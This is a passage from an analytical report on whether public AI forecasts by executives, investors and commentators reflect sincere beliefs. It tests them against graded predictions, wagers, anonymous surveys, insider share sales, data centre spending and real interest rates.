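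- All code written anywhere, counted by lines. This is the most literal reading, but nobody measures it, and a single script can generate millions of useless lines.
- Economically useful code. Amodei was talking about jobs, so one commenter thought this the likeliest meaning. It is hard to measure too.
- Code that large technology companies accept into their products. jessicata thought this closer to the point and put the share below 90% in September 2025.
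- Anthropic's own code. Another commenter linked to an analysis which concluded that even this was below 90%, measured by lines.

jessicata graded the prediction false "in the relevant sense". The commenter who defended the literal reading also thought Amodei was probably wrong, but suspected that the true share was high. No reading makes the prediction clearly right, and any error is on the side that benefits Anthropic. Its size is uncertain. If AI's share of useful code reached 90% in March 2026, for example, Amodei was six months too fast, which is a small error by the standards of AI forecasting.

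Amodei's May 2025 forecast that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% can't count for or against him yet, because its window of one to five years doesn't close until May 2030. He also said "could" without giving a probability, so even unemployment of 4% in 2030 wouldn't strictly prove him wrong. A forecast by Guive Assadi in the same collection of predictions can be scored. Assadi put the chance of American unemployment staying above 10% for any six months in the next five years at less than 30%, which will give a Brier score below 0.09 if it doesn't happen and above 0.49 if it does.

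This forecast also shows how hard it is to tell which direction of error would benefit the forecaster. Predicting high unemployment might attract investors, because it implies that Anthropic's products will work extremely well, but it also invites regulation and public anger. Before looking at the outcome, a researcher should decide which error would favour the forecaster, because otherwise an error in either direction will seem to confirm a motive.

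Company leaders have tended to predict faster progress in capabilities than occurred, and forecasters without company shares have tended to predict slower progress. That fits incentive-driven bias, but it also fits inside knowledge combined with some optimism, especially since Hassabis was closer on the Millennium problems than most people with no commercial interest. On adoption, the only comparison is between Amodei's forecast about code and outsiders' forecasts about revenue, which are different things. A better test would compare what AI companies and outsiders predicted about the same company's revenue. Too few forecasts about social effects have resolved for any comparison.

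### Audits of public predictions

Collections of graded predictions seem to offer much more data, but the people who grade them often have interests of their own. The longest record is in the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by Air Street Capital, a firm that invests in AI start-ups. Its writers have graded 69 of their own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Their success rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses and 67% if they count as hits. For the 2025 predictions the range is wider, from 20% to 70%, because five of the ten were partial hits. The writers advise readers to treat partial hits "with appropriate suspicion".

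The writers' account of their misses shows the direction of their errors, which a hit rate does not. They say they usually got the timing wrong. In 2023, for instance, they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion on training a single model within a year, but this happened later. That forecast was too fast, as an investor's stake would suggest. However, they say their worst recent miss was a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, which was too slow. They also did better on what companies would build and sell (75%, with half credit for partial hits) than on investment (38%), where an investor would be expected to do well, although the investment figure rests on only four predictions.

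jessicata's collection of predictions about 2025 looks more damning. Of 11 graded predictions, one was correct, one partly correct and nine false, and eight of the nine were too fast. If errors were equally likely in either direction, at least eight of nine would be too fast only about 2% of the time. But jessicata chose the predictions for their interest, and points out that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be those who expect impressive results.

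The eight predictions that were too fast include Musk's that AI would be smarter than any single human, Amodei's about code, and one by the programmer Victor Taelin, who expected his own company to have AGI by the end of the year. Most of the others came from commentators with no obvious company stake, though a bold prediction can win them followers. One predicted that within six months an AI agent called Manus would be good enough to replace half of all white-collar jobs. The only correct prediction was by Marcus, who said that no AI system would manage more than four of a set of ten difficult tasks. An error by him could hardly have favoured AI companies, but one correct prediction doesn't tell us whether a professional sceptic's errors tend to underestimate AI. jessicata also graded one of their own predictions and marked it false because it underestimated AI.

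Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who warns that society is unprepared for advanced AI, came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey. She found that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and greatly underestimated revenue, which she forecast at $17 billion. Both fast benchmark progress and rapid revenue growth would support her warnings, so a single incentive doesn't seem to explain errors in opposite directions. She was reviewing her own forecasts, but AI Digest's partners at Sage, who ran the survey, had determined the outcomes.

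Some of her forecasts for the end of 2026 can already be judged. She gave roughly an 80% chance that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof almost certainly meets that standard, which gives her forecast a Brier score of 0.64. This time she underestimated how soon AI would gain a capability.

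### Does "two to three years away" stay put?

Some forecasts never reach their date because the forecaster keeps postponing it. A constant-distance test detects this by comparing how far away a forecaster says an event is at different times. Someone who said in 2022 that AGI would arrive in 2025 should say in 2024 that it is one year away, unless something has changed their mind. If they say "three years" again, their predicted date has moved two years in two years. Dividing the change in the predicted date by the time between the statements gives 0 if the date stays fixed and 1 if it moves a year later for every year that passes.

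Musk has made enough dated statements for a rough test. The second comes from the Forecasting Research Institute and the third from jessicata.

| When Musk said it | What AI would be | Latest date | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | 20 months |
| December 2024 | Beyond the intelligence of any single human | End of 2025 | 12 months |
| 2025 | Smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | 12–24 months |
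| August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | 16 months |

During 2024 Musk kept the same predicted date, so the time remaining shrank, as it should. But over the whole period, his date moved 24 months later in 28 months, a ratio of 0.86. His definitions also changed, so he may have been making several predictions rather than postponing one. The last definition excludes physical work, which makes it easier to meet than "anything" in 2025, yet he gave it a later date.

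A forecaster who keeps predicting a breakthrough the same number of years away is suspicious but can be honest. If a breakthrough is equally likely in every year, the expected wait never gets shorter. At a steady rate of 0.25 breakthroughs a year, there is always a 50% chance of one within about 2.8 years, so a forecaster could truthfully say "about three years" every year until it happens. But at that rate, there is only an 8% chance of waiting more than ten years. After a decade of failed predictions, an honest forecaster should conclude that the assumed rate was too high and forecast a longer wait.

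Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, passes the test easily. In 2025 he remarked that his forecast "now means a 50% chance of AGI in the next 3 years", which points to 2028, a date he had been giving for more than a decade. During that time Google bought DeepMind and his stake in AI's success presumably grew enormously, but his date hardly moved, though it may still be wrong.

Amodei and Hassabis haven't made comparable statements far enough apart for this test. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and elsewhere that year he said it was quite likely in the next two to three years. If he is still saying "two to three years" in 2028, the test will count against him. In 2025 Hassabis said that AI able to invent a theory like relativity was probably three to five years away, but in August he put AGI five to ten years away. A researcher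 who took one statement from each year could easily mistake such differences in wording for a moving date.

The same test applies to predictions of failure. François Chollet, an AI researcher, suggested in 2025 that the AI bubble might burst in 2026. If a sceptic predicts every year that a crash will come the next year, the predicted date is receding as Musk's has. A sceptic who says only that human-level AI is "very far away" can't fail this test, because they have given no date.

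Armstrong and Sotala applied a version of this test to the whole field in 2012. They collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to 1950, and found that more than a third placed it 16 to 25 years after the prediction. The spreadsheet error in their paper concerned who counted as an expert, so it doesn't affect this result. Many of the forecasters made their predictions long before anyone could own valuable shares in an AI company. Predicted dates can evidently keep moving later without large financial stakes, perhaps because a date two decades away is close enough to interest people but far enough away that the forecaster has little fear of being embarrassed by it.

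### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

Armstrong and Sotala also tested for a non-financial stake. Someone who hopes that advanced AI will cure ageing has a strong reason to believe it will arrive before they die. The idea that people tend to predict such technologies for just before the end of their own lives is known as the Maes–Garreau law, after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau.

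To test the law, a researcher subtracts the predicted year from the year in which the forecaster can expect to die. For example, a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old in 2000 might both expect to live to 80. If both predict AI for 2030, the younger has 20 years to spare and the older will miss it by 15. If they instead predicted what they hoped to live to see, the younger might say 2045 and the older 2010, leaving both with five years to spare. Armstrong and Sotala found that the gaps varied widely and did not cluster in this way, so the predictions did not support the law.

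Counting how many people predict AI within their lifetime isn't enough to show wishful thinking. Most adults can expect to live at least another 20 years, so a typical forecast of 16 to 25 years will often fall within the forecaster's lifetime by coincidence. Comparing age groups is more informative, since wishful thinking should make older people predict earlier dates. But one of jessicata's readers had the impression from the 2025 predictions that older people, usually researchers, expected slower progress.

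Age has an advantage over shares or salaries in a test of bias because nobody can choose their birth year based on their views on AI. Selection effects are still possible, since a 75-year-old who expects AI in five years has more reason to publish the prediction than one who expects it in fifty.

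## Comparing public forecasts with wagers and anonymous answers

Resolved forecasts can't show whether the people who made them believed what they said, but bets and anonymous answers sometimes can.

### The probability behind a bet

Someone who bets that an event will happen wins an amount b with probability p and loses their stake, a, with probability 1 − p. They should expect to gain if p × b is larger than (1 − p) × a. The lowest probability at which the bet makes sense is therefore:

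minimum probability = a / (a + b)

In August 2026, three people who think AI may soon cause explosive economic growth bet against two who doubt it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) says the first side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person, in any quarter through the end of 2033, is at least 15% above its highest level from a year or more earlier. The philosopher William MacAskill risks $10,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen risk $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho risk $240,000 against their combined $60,000. The bet makes sense for MacAskill's side only if they think their chance of winning is at least 60/(60 + 240), or 20%, and for Moll's side only if they think it is no higher than that. The bet shows only these limits, because MacAskill would accept the same terms whether he thought the chance was 25% or 90%.

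The formula assumes that bettors value a dollar equally in every outcome and care only about the money. The table uses invented circumstances to show how the minimum changes when those assumptions fail for someone who, like Albanie, risks $25,000 to win $100,000.

| Circumstance | Formula | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|
| Only the money matters | a / (a + b) | 20% |
| Risk-averse bettor who owns $50,000 | ln(W / (W − a)) / ln((W + b) / (W − a)) | 39% |
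| The same bettor with $1 million | As above | 21% |
| Publicity worth $5,000, win or lose | (a − v) / (a + b) | 16% |
| Publicity worth $25,000, win or lose | As above | 0% |
| Stake locked away for 7.5 years without interest, when it could have earned 3% a year | a(1 + r)ᵗ / (a + b) | 25% |
| Money worth half as much if the bet is won | a / (a + wb) | 33% |
| Money worthless if the bet is won | As above, with w = 0 | 100% |

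Here W is the bettor's wealth, v is the value of the publicity, r is the yearly return, t is the number of years, and w is the value of a dollar after a win. The risk-averse bettor gets equal satisfaction from each doubling of wealth. Greater wealth moves the minimum back towards 20%, but a rich bettor may also care so little about the stake that the publicity matters more.

The real bet needs no correction for locked-up money, because nobody had to deposit any. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, so his minimum depends on how useful that donation would still be after explosive growth.

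The publicity correction matters most when testing for incentive-driven bias, because v includes a forecaster's stake in being believed. Victor Taelin, a programmer, predicted that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025 and, according to jessicata, offered to bet up to $100,000 on it. If such an offer attracted more than $100,000 in extra investment, a founder would profit even if he were certain to lose the bet. There is no evidence that Taelin thought this way, but his offer doesn't rule it out.

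### Bets on machines matching people

Two months after leaving OpenAI, the policy researcher Miles Brundage bet $20,000 against $2,000 from Gary Marcus. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, by Marcus and Brundage, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Ordinary adults can do some of the tasks, such as following the plot of a new film. Others, such as writing Pulitzer-calibre books or Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries, would challenge the best humans.

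To expect to break even on the bet, Brundage must believe AI has at least a 20/22, or 91%, chance of succeeding. Marcus needs only a 9% chance that AI will fall short, so he could have accepted even if he thought Brundage was probably right. Both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

Both have also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. The 91% therefore assumes that Brundage would have given away $20,000 anyway and sees no value in a charity Marcus chooses. If he values Marcus's choice half as much as his own, losing costs him the equivalent of $10,000, and his minimum falls to 83%.

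That is still a confident bet, and it matches his 2025 prediction of "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027". The match is modest evidence that he wasn't exaggerating in public.

The bet remains open. In early 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The AI proofs of autumn 2026 have improved Brundage's prospects on two tasks, scientific discovery and converting mathematical proofs into a form that computers can check. But Marcus wins if AI fails at any three tasks, and the judges may take months to decide.

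A much older bet, also still open, is Kapor's (2002) *Bet 1*, which predicts that no machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. The test asks whether a computer can pass for a human in a text conversation. Ray Kurzweil took the other side, and $20,000 will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins or to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. If each man paid half, the bet would seem to make sense for Kurzweil only if he thought a machine had at least a 50% chance of passing by then.

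That figure is meaningless because the stakes are locked up until the bet ends. Gwern's *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* points out that the Long Now Foundation, which runs the bet, keeps half the growth of the invested stakes. If the fund earns 6% a year, the $20,000 will grow to about $44,000 over 27 years. A bettor who invested $10,000 independently at the same rate would have about $48,000 to give away, so even someone certain of winning could do more for charity by not betting. A programmer who wrote the site's original software, commenting on Gwern's *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, agreed with this kind of analysis but said that nobody makes such a bet to raise more money for charity, since the aim is to make a public point.

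Kurzweil's behaviour in 2014 is better evidence of sincerity than his stake. That year a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was widely said to have passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking and posted a transcript, although a pass would have favoured his side of the bet. He gave up little by doing so, since the chatbot had passed a different test from the one in the bet. By 2025, forecasters answering a Metaculus question written by Matthew Barnett (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning.

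In 2025, Tamay Besiroglu made another bet, with the mathematician Daniel Litt, that within five years AI would be able to produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, for at most $100,000 each. Besiroglu described the odds as 3:1 in his favour, so he would break even on average if his chance of winning were 25%. The Riemann hypothesis belongs to number theory, so its proof in November 2026 makes him likely to win early, unless the proof cost more than the limit.

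### Bets on the end of the world

A person who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win, so the economist Bryan Caplan paid his opponent in advance. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he describes giving $100 in 2017 to Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects AI to destroy humanity. If people are still living on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation.

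Yudkowsky's acceptance of the bet is very weak evidence of how likely he thought the end of the world was. He comes out $100 ahead if the world ends and $100 behind if it doesn't, which would imply a probability of at least 50% if the timing of the payments didn't matter. But he has the use of Caplan's $100 for 13 years. Anyone who could earn 5.5% a year above inflation would double the money in that time and could repay Caplan from the proceeds, so the bet would cost them nothing even if they thought extinction impossible. Caplan calls it primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. If Yudkowsky could borrow at a lower rate than that, an ordinary loan would have served him better, since he wouldn't have to repay it after the end of the world either. The terms also include a joke that Yudkowsky hopes to exploit Caplan's perfect betting record to keep the world intact.

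*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) announced a similar deal with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 plus inflation on the same date in 2030. Both bets are still open. Doubling money in under four years takes a return of more than 19% a year, so this bet is harder to explain as a cheap loan. If 5.5% is the right return for comparing money now with money later, the bet is worth taking for Colbourn only if he thinks the chance of extinction is at least 38%, whereas Yudkowsky's was worth taking even if he thought the chance was zero. But someone who wants to warn the public might pay a sum as small as $250 for the attention.

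### What a refused bet shows

Caplan adds that none of Yudkowsky's other followers had tried to make this bet with him, and that he had never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims to be nearly certain that the world will end by 2030. It is much weaker against someone who puts the chance at 30%, because they would expect to lose the bet, and heavy borrowing would probably ruin them. People who hope to prevent a catastrophe also have reasons to stay solvent.

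Musk's silence is even harder to interpret. In 2022 he tweeted that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, challenged him to bet on it, and he is not known to have accepted. If both sides had risked $500,000, anyone who thought AGI "most likely" by then should have expected to gain. But accepting would also have given his critics publicity. If avoiding that was worth $500,000 to Musk, a tiny fraction of his fortune, the probability of winning he needed to break even would have been (500,000 + 500,000)/1,000,000, or 100%. He could have been completely sincere and still had no reason to accept. A refusal is more informative when the stake matters to the person refusing and they normally accept bets.

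People who predict that the AI boom will fail can face the same test. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) agreed on revenue thresholds that would count as a crash by the end of 2026. One was Anthropic earning less than $400 million in a year. Remmelt gave himself roughly a 25% chance of winning, while Marcus gave him about 4%. Because they published these probabilities, readers don't have to infer them from the odds. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. Remmelt has almost certainly lost, but his willingness to risk money suggests that he believed his warning.

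### Anonymous answers from the AI industry

In November 2025 the organisers of Cerebral Valley, an AI conference in San Francisco, surveyed their guests anonymously before the event. More than 300 took part, most of them founders of AI companies, followed by investors. *What insiders anonymously think about the AI race* (Heath, 2025) lists the results. The median respondent expected OpenAI's yearly revenue rate to be $30 billion at the end of 2026. Altman had said it would reach $20 billion by the end of 2025, so the median forecast implied 50% growth from his figure. Respondents ranked OpenAI second, behind the search company Perplexity, among start-ups worth over $1 billion that they would bet against, but it also came second among the companies they most wanted to invest in.

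The organisers saw a gap between public and private views. Renbarger, Weber and Dotan (2025) wrote in *AI Leaders Tout Agents & Wave Off Bubble Fears* that many guests were bullish on stage but some were more cautious in private. Newcomer's *12 Videos from CVAI* describes the audience as "a bit more restrained when given anonymity".

The survey can't establish this, though it may be true. The people on stage were a small, selected part of the audience, and nobody asked them the same questions in public and in private. Founders who compete with OpenAI may also sincerely expect it to grow slowly, and saying so does them no harm.

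The answers about AGI don't show much hidden doubt either. The most common answer was 2030, which Heath took as a sign of weak faith in near-term progress. But respondents were asked when an independent panel would declare AGI under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and he concedes that this may have affected the answers. A respondent could expect AGI in 2028 and the declaration in 2030. In any case, 2030 is only about a year after the latest date that fits Altman's public forecast.

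A better survey would ask a random half of the guests to sign their answers and promise the other half anonymity. Since chance would decide who signed, selection couldn't explain a gap between the two groups. With 150 people in each group, the survey could reliably detect a gap of about a third of a standard deviation.

Informal accounts of what insiders think in private differ. Dash (2025) writes in *The Majority AI View* that very few tech workers agree with the hype of the industry's "tycoons". Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing a podcast interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, reports that Sun's off-the-record interviews in Silicon Valley found many AI researchers who expect mass job losses, and some who see a chance that their technology will kill everyone. Both accounts could be right, since Dash describes tech workers in general and Sun describes AI researchers. Neither measures how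 many people say one thing in public and another in private.

### Guessing what colleagues think

People may also hold back forecasts of fast progress for fear of looking foolish. If many do, their colleagues will hear mostly cautious opinions and underestimate how many people privately expect fast progress. Researchers can look for this by asking each person for their own forecast and a guess at their peers' median forecast.

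In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts on whether computers will become capable of subjective experience. Participants were paid partly for how accurately they guessed their peers' answers.

| Group | Average guess at the group's median | Actual median chance by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts (18) | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers (18) | 42% | 50.5% |
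| Philosophers, scientists and social scientists (20) | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters (7) | 30.4% | 15% |
| People with no specific expertise (4) | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts guessed 18 percentage points too low, a gap that chance would produce only about 1% of the time. Caviola and Saad suggest that social or professional pressure may discourage people from voicing early dates. They also say participants may have thought they had special insight or considered their peers too conservative. The survey may also have attracted people who expect conscious computers soon, and participants may not have allowed for this.

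The other groups' guesses make the social-pressure explanation less convincing. Four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 34%, although their actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. Participants may have assumed that most people would say about a third, in which case any group whose median was far from a third would guess badly. The professional forecasters guessed twice their group's actual median, so social pressure could explain their error only if it pushed in the opposite direction.

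If AI experts hold back, financial stakes in AI companies are probably not the reason. Only two of the 67 participants worked in industry, and a company that wanted to excite investors would have little reason to discourage early dates. Concern for their reputations as scholars is a more likely reason. The result concerns consciousness, an unusually awkward subject, and may not extend to forecasts of AI capabilities.

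### Emails released after lawsuits

Internal emails can be useful private forecasts because they carry a date and their writers usually don't expect the public to read them. After Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, the company published an email he had sent its leaders in December 2018. In it, he gave OpenAI a 0% chance of staying relevant beside Google DeepMind unless its execution and resources changed dramatically.

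Nobody can score this forecast, because OpenAI's resources did change dramatically. Musk had an incentive to be pessimistic, because he was urging the company to find billions of dollars a year and a hopeless forecast supported his argument. Companies in a lawsuit also choose which emails to publish. A fair test would need all of a leader's internal forecasts from a given period and what the leader was telling investors at the time.

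### When public and private forecasts agree

If someone gives the same forecast in public, in an anonymous survey and in a bet large enough to matter to them, they are almost certainly not misstating their views strategically, though they may still have talked themselves into those views.

A hypothetical founder tells investors that there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2030. With the same information but no shares in her company, she would have said 40%. Owning the shares has changed what she believes, so she also answers 80% in an anonymous survey. She then accepts a bet that risks $60,000 to win $40,000 if AGI arrives by 2030, which breaks even at a probability of 60%. She expects to gain $20,000 on average (0.8 × $40,000 − 0.2 × $60,000). At the unbiased probability of 40%, she should expect to lose $20,000.

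The bet and the survey both confirm that she is honest, yet her forecast is 40 percentage points too high. One lost bet wouldn't expose the error, since even an unbiased forecaster who says 80% is wrong a fifth of the time. But if 20 such founders made similar bets on unrelated milestones, they would expect to win a combined $400,000 and would, on average, lose that much. Losses on that scale would show that the founders had been overconfident but wouldn't explain why.

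## Comparing public forecasts with investments, share sales and market prices

Few forecasters bet on their predictions, but nearly all have savings, and some control company budgets or investment funds. How they invest can be evidence of whether they believe their forecasts, but it is hard to interpret because people buy and sell for many reasons, and investors profit from a correct forecast only if the price doesn't already reflect it. An engineer who is certain of AGI by 2028 may sensibly sell her AI shares if she thinks other investors expect it by 2027. A sceptic may own Nvidia shares only because his index fund holds them.

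### Insiders who sell their shares

Suppose a chief executive says in August that AI will transform every industry within two years, then sells $20 million of company shares in September. The sale may have an innocent explanation, even though it looks hypocritical.

Many American executives sell shares under a pre-arranged trading plan, called a 10b5-1 plan after the rule that permits it. They fix the dates, prices or amounts while they have no inside information, and since 2023 directors and officers have had to wait at least 90 days before the first sale. If a chief executive adopts a plan in March and the shares are sold in September, the sale reflects what he wanted in March. Researchers should therefore compare an executive's statements with the date he adopted the plan, which companies now disclose. An executive who knows when a sale will happen can also abuse the plan by timing an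 optimistic statement to come before the sale.

Taxes force some sales. Employees usually owe income tax when their shares vest, so someone with a 40% tax rate may sell 400 of every 1,000 shares that day, whatever they think of the company.

Diversification probably matters most. A standard formula from portfolio theory gives the fraction of their wealth that a cautious investor should keep in one risky asset:

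fraction to hold = (expected return − safe return) / (risk aversion × volatility²)

Suppose an employee expects her shares to return 25% a year with a volatility of 50%, while safe bonds pay 4%. If her risk aversion is 2, a moderate value, she should hold 0.21/(2 × 0.25), or 42%, of her wealth in the shares. If the shares make up nearly all her wealth, she should sell more than half of them, even though she expects them to do extremely well. Keeping 95% of her wealth in them would make sense only if she expected a return of more than 50% a year. Holding shares she is free to sell is therefore stronger evidence of optimism than selling them is of doubt.

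A fair test would compare each insider's sales after optimistic AI statements with the same insider's sales at other times, then measure the shares' abnormal return over the following year. It would exclude tax sales and date planned sales by when the insider adopted the plan. If sales rise and the shares later lag, the insiders probably thought the price was too high. If the shares do not lag, the insiders may simply have used a good moment to diversify. The test also works for pessimists such as short sellers, who profit when a share falls and might publish a gloomy AI forecast, then close their positions once the price has dropped.

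The closest peer-reviewed evidence is about public attention, not AI statements. Sattar Mansi and three colleagues studied thousands of insider trades from 2014 to 2020, using Google searches to measure public attention to each company. According to a summary from Virginia Tech, where Mansi works, insiders were significantly more likely to sell when attention was high and to buy when it faded. Insiders at companies with low-priced, volatile shares that attract people hoping for a huge gain were nearly twice as likely to time their trades this way as those at larger, more stable companies. This makes it plausible that executives would sell shares during AI hype. But the trades predate ChatGPT, and the pattern doesn't show whether executives created the attention or took advantage of it.

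Malik (2026), in *Insider Trading as a Signal of Overvaluation*, studied insider trades at AI companies from 2019 to 2024. Insider sales preceded significantly weaker returns, and insiders bought fewer shares after ChatGPT's launch. This is an undergraduate thesis, and its abstract gives a sample of 120 firms but lists 62 AI firms and 60 others, which add up to 122. It deserves little weight until someone repeats the analysis. Malik also did not connect the sales with anything the sellers had said, and an executive can sincerely expect rapid AI progress and still think AI shares are overpriced.

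Employees of private companies have much less choice about when to sell. They usually wait for the company to arrange a sale to investors, so the timing isn't evidence of their own views. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI had authorised sales of up to about $10.3 billion, so staff left more than a third of the allowance unused. This suggests that many were in no hurry to sell, though some may have been waiting for a better price or a lower tax bill. Anthropic's 2025 buyback let each person sell at most a fifth of their holding, up to $2 million. Under that cap, an employee who secretly expects a crash may sell the same amount as one who wants to buy a house.

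Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 will make better evidence possible. If its staff face the usual six-month ban on sales after an IPO, they can sell from about May 2027. Directors and senior officers must report their trades within two business days, so researchers could compare those trades with their forecasts, but ordinary engineers' sales will stay private.

### Data centres and other people's money

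AI companies often cite their spending on data centres as proof that they believe their public forecasts. Hyperscale data centres, which draw at least 100 megawatts each, had a total capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the total for the end of 2030. The median expert expected 92 gigawatts, superforecasters expected 86 and the public expected 83. Some panellists thought the build-out was a bubble.

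Spending that a company can't reverse is better evidence of its beliefs than an announcement, which may include options it can later drop. But a company may spend the money even if it has considerable doubt about demand. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will be worth $20 billion if demand for AI is strong, or $4 billion if it isn't. Leaving interest aside, building it breaks even when the chance of strong demand is 6/16, or 37.5%. If the company borrows $7 billion of the cost and can walk away from the debt, its owners risk only $3 billion to gain $10 billion, and their break-even chance falls to 3/13, or 23%. If demand is weak, the lenders lose the other $3 billion. A chief executive who owns 2% of the company risks $60 million, and may recover much of that if the construction impresses investors and raises the share price.

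Data centres are also a bet on demand for computing rather than on AGI. A company can sell the capacity to customers who want chatbots and video, so its spending is better evidence of how much adoption it expects than of when it expects human-level AI. For the same reason, Amodei's caution about buying computing capacity doesn't contradict his early dates for human-level AI.

Some economists have tried to infer expectations from total AI spending. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) cites a model by Wachter and Wachter in which the big technology companies' AI spending, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected economic growth, with large uncertainty. Because the model takes the industry's forecasts as an input, it can't be an independent check on them.

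### Funds run by forecasters

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a series of essays in June 2024 that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". At about the same time he set up an investment firm, Situational Awareness, which has bought shares in companies that supply chips, electricity and data centres. If he has put much of his own money into the fund, that is good evidence that he believes at least part of what he wrote. His investments could still do well if AGI came in 2040, as long as companies kept building data centres, so a profit would not confirm his date.

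Running a fund also gives a forecaster a new financial stake. Suppose a hypothetical fund holds $1 billion, of which $10 million belongs to the manager, and charges investors the traditional hedge fund fees of 2% of their money each year and 20% of any gains. The 2% fee brings in about $20 million a year whether or not the forecasts are right. If the forecasts fail and the fund loses half its value, the manager loses $5 million in savings, a quarter of one year's fee. If a widely read essay attracts another $500 million, the fee rises by $10 million a year. The manager has a reputation to protect and earns far more if the fund does well, but can profit from persuading people long before anyone knows whether the forecasts were right.

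A fund therefore makes strategic misstatement less likely when the manager's own savings are at risk, but makes motivated belief more likely. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the manager's wealth is in the fund and whether the fund is still accepting money. Aschenbrenner's essays and his firm appeared too close together for a before-and-after comparison. Researchers could instead check whether a manager's published forecast dates move earlier during fundraising and later again once the fund closes to new investors. For a fund that bets against AI shares, they would look for later dates during fundraising. Large American funds must also report their holdings of listed shares every quarter, but the reports appear up to 45 days after the quarter ends and leave out short positions, so a bet against AI shares could be missing.

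### Why expected AI should raise interest rates

Government bonds offer evidence that doesn't depend on any forecaster's salary or fees. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would be much higher if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon, or to kill everyone.

The argument starts with a person deciding whether to save a little more. Saving one dollar means consuming one dollar less this year and 1 + r dollars more next year, where r is the real interest rate. An extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already rich. Economists usually assume that its value falls in proportion to consumption raised to the power θ, so with θ = 1, doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. If consumption grows at rate g, next year's dollar is worth 1/(1 + g)^θ as much as this year's. The person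 also discounts the future by a rate ρ out of simple impatience, and has a probability x of not being alive to spend the money because humanity has gone extinct. Saving is just worthwhile when:

1 = (1 + r) × (1 − x) / ((1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^θ)

For small values, this is approximately:

r = ρ + θg + x

With ρ = 1%, θ = 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone knew that AI would raise growth to 30%, they would expect to be rich in the future anyway and wouldn't want to save unless the rate rose to about 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but the yearly risk of extinction rose to 5%, the rate would be about 8%.

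Uncertainty weakens the effect considerably. Suppose there is a 50% chance that growth will jump to 30% in 20 years and stay there, and a 50% chance that it will remain at 2%. The 30-year interest rate should then be only about 5%, although expected average growth of nearly 7% over those 30 years would suggest almost 8%. Savers value money most in the future where they are still relatively poor, so the future without an AI boom matters most to their decision.

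Chow and colleagues included this kind of uncertainty in a model where AI has some chance of arriving each year. They assumed that AI would have an 85% chance of raising growth to 30% and a 15% chance of causing extinction.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
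| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real rates had never exceeded 5% in the data they used. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" the arrival of such AI within ten years. The predicted rate depended little on whether investors expected a boom or a catastrophe, rising only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the assumed chance of AI causing extinction rose from 0% to 100%. Interest rates therefore can't show whether investors agree with the optimists or with the people who warn of disaster.

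Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless, and the winning company might be private. Even a boom could lower share prices, because faster growth would raise the interest rate investors use to discount future profits.

### Do interest rates follow expected growth?

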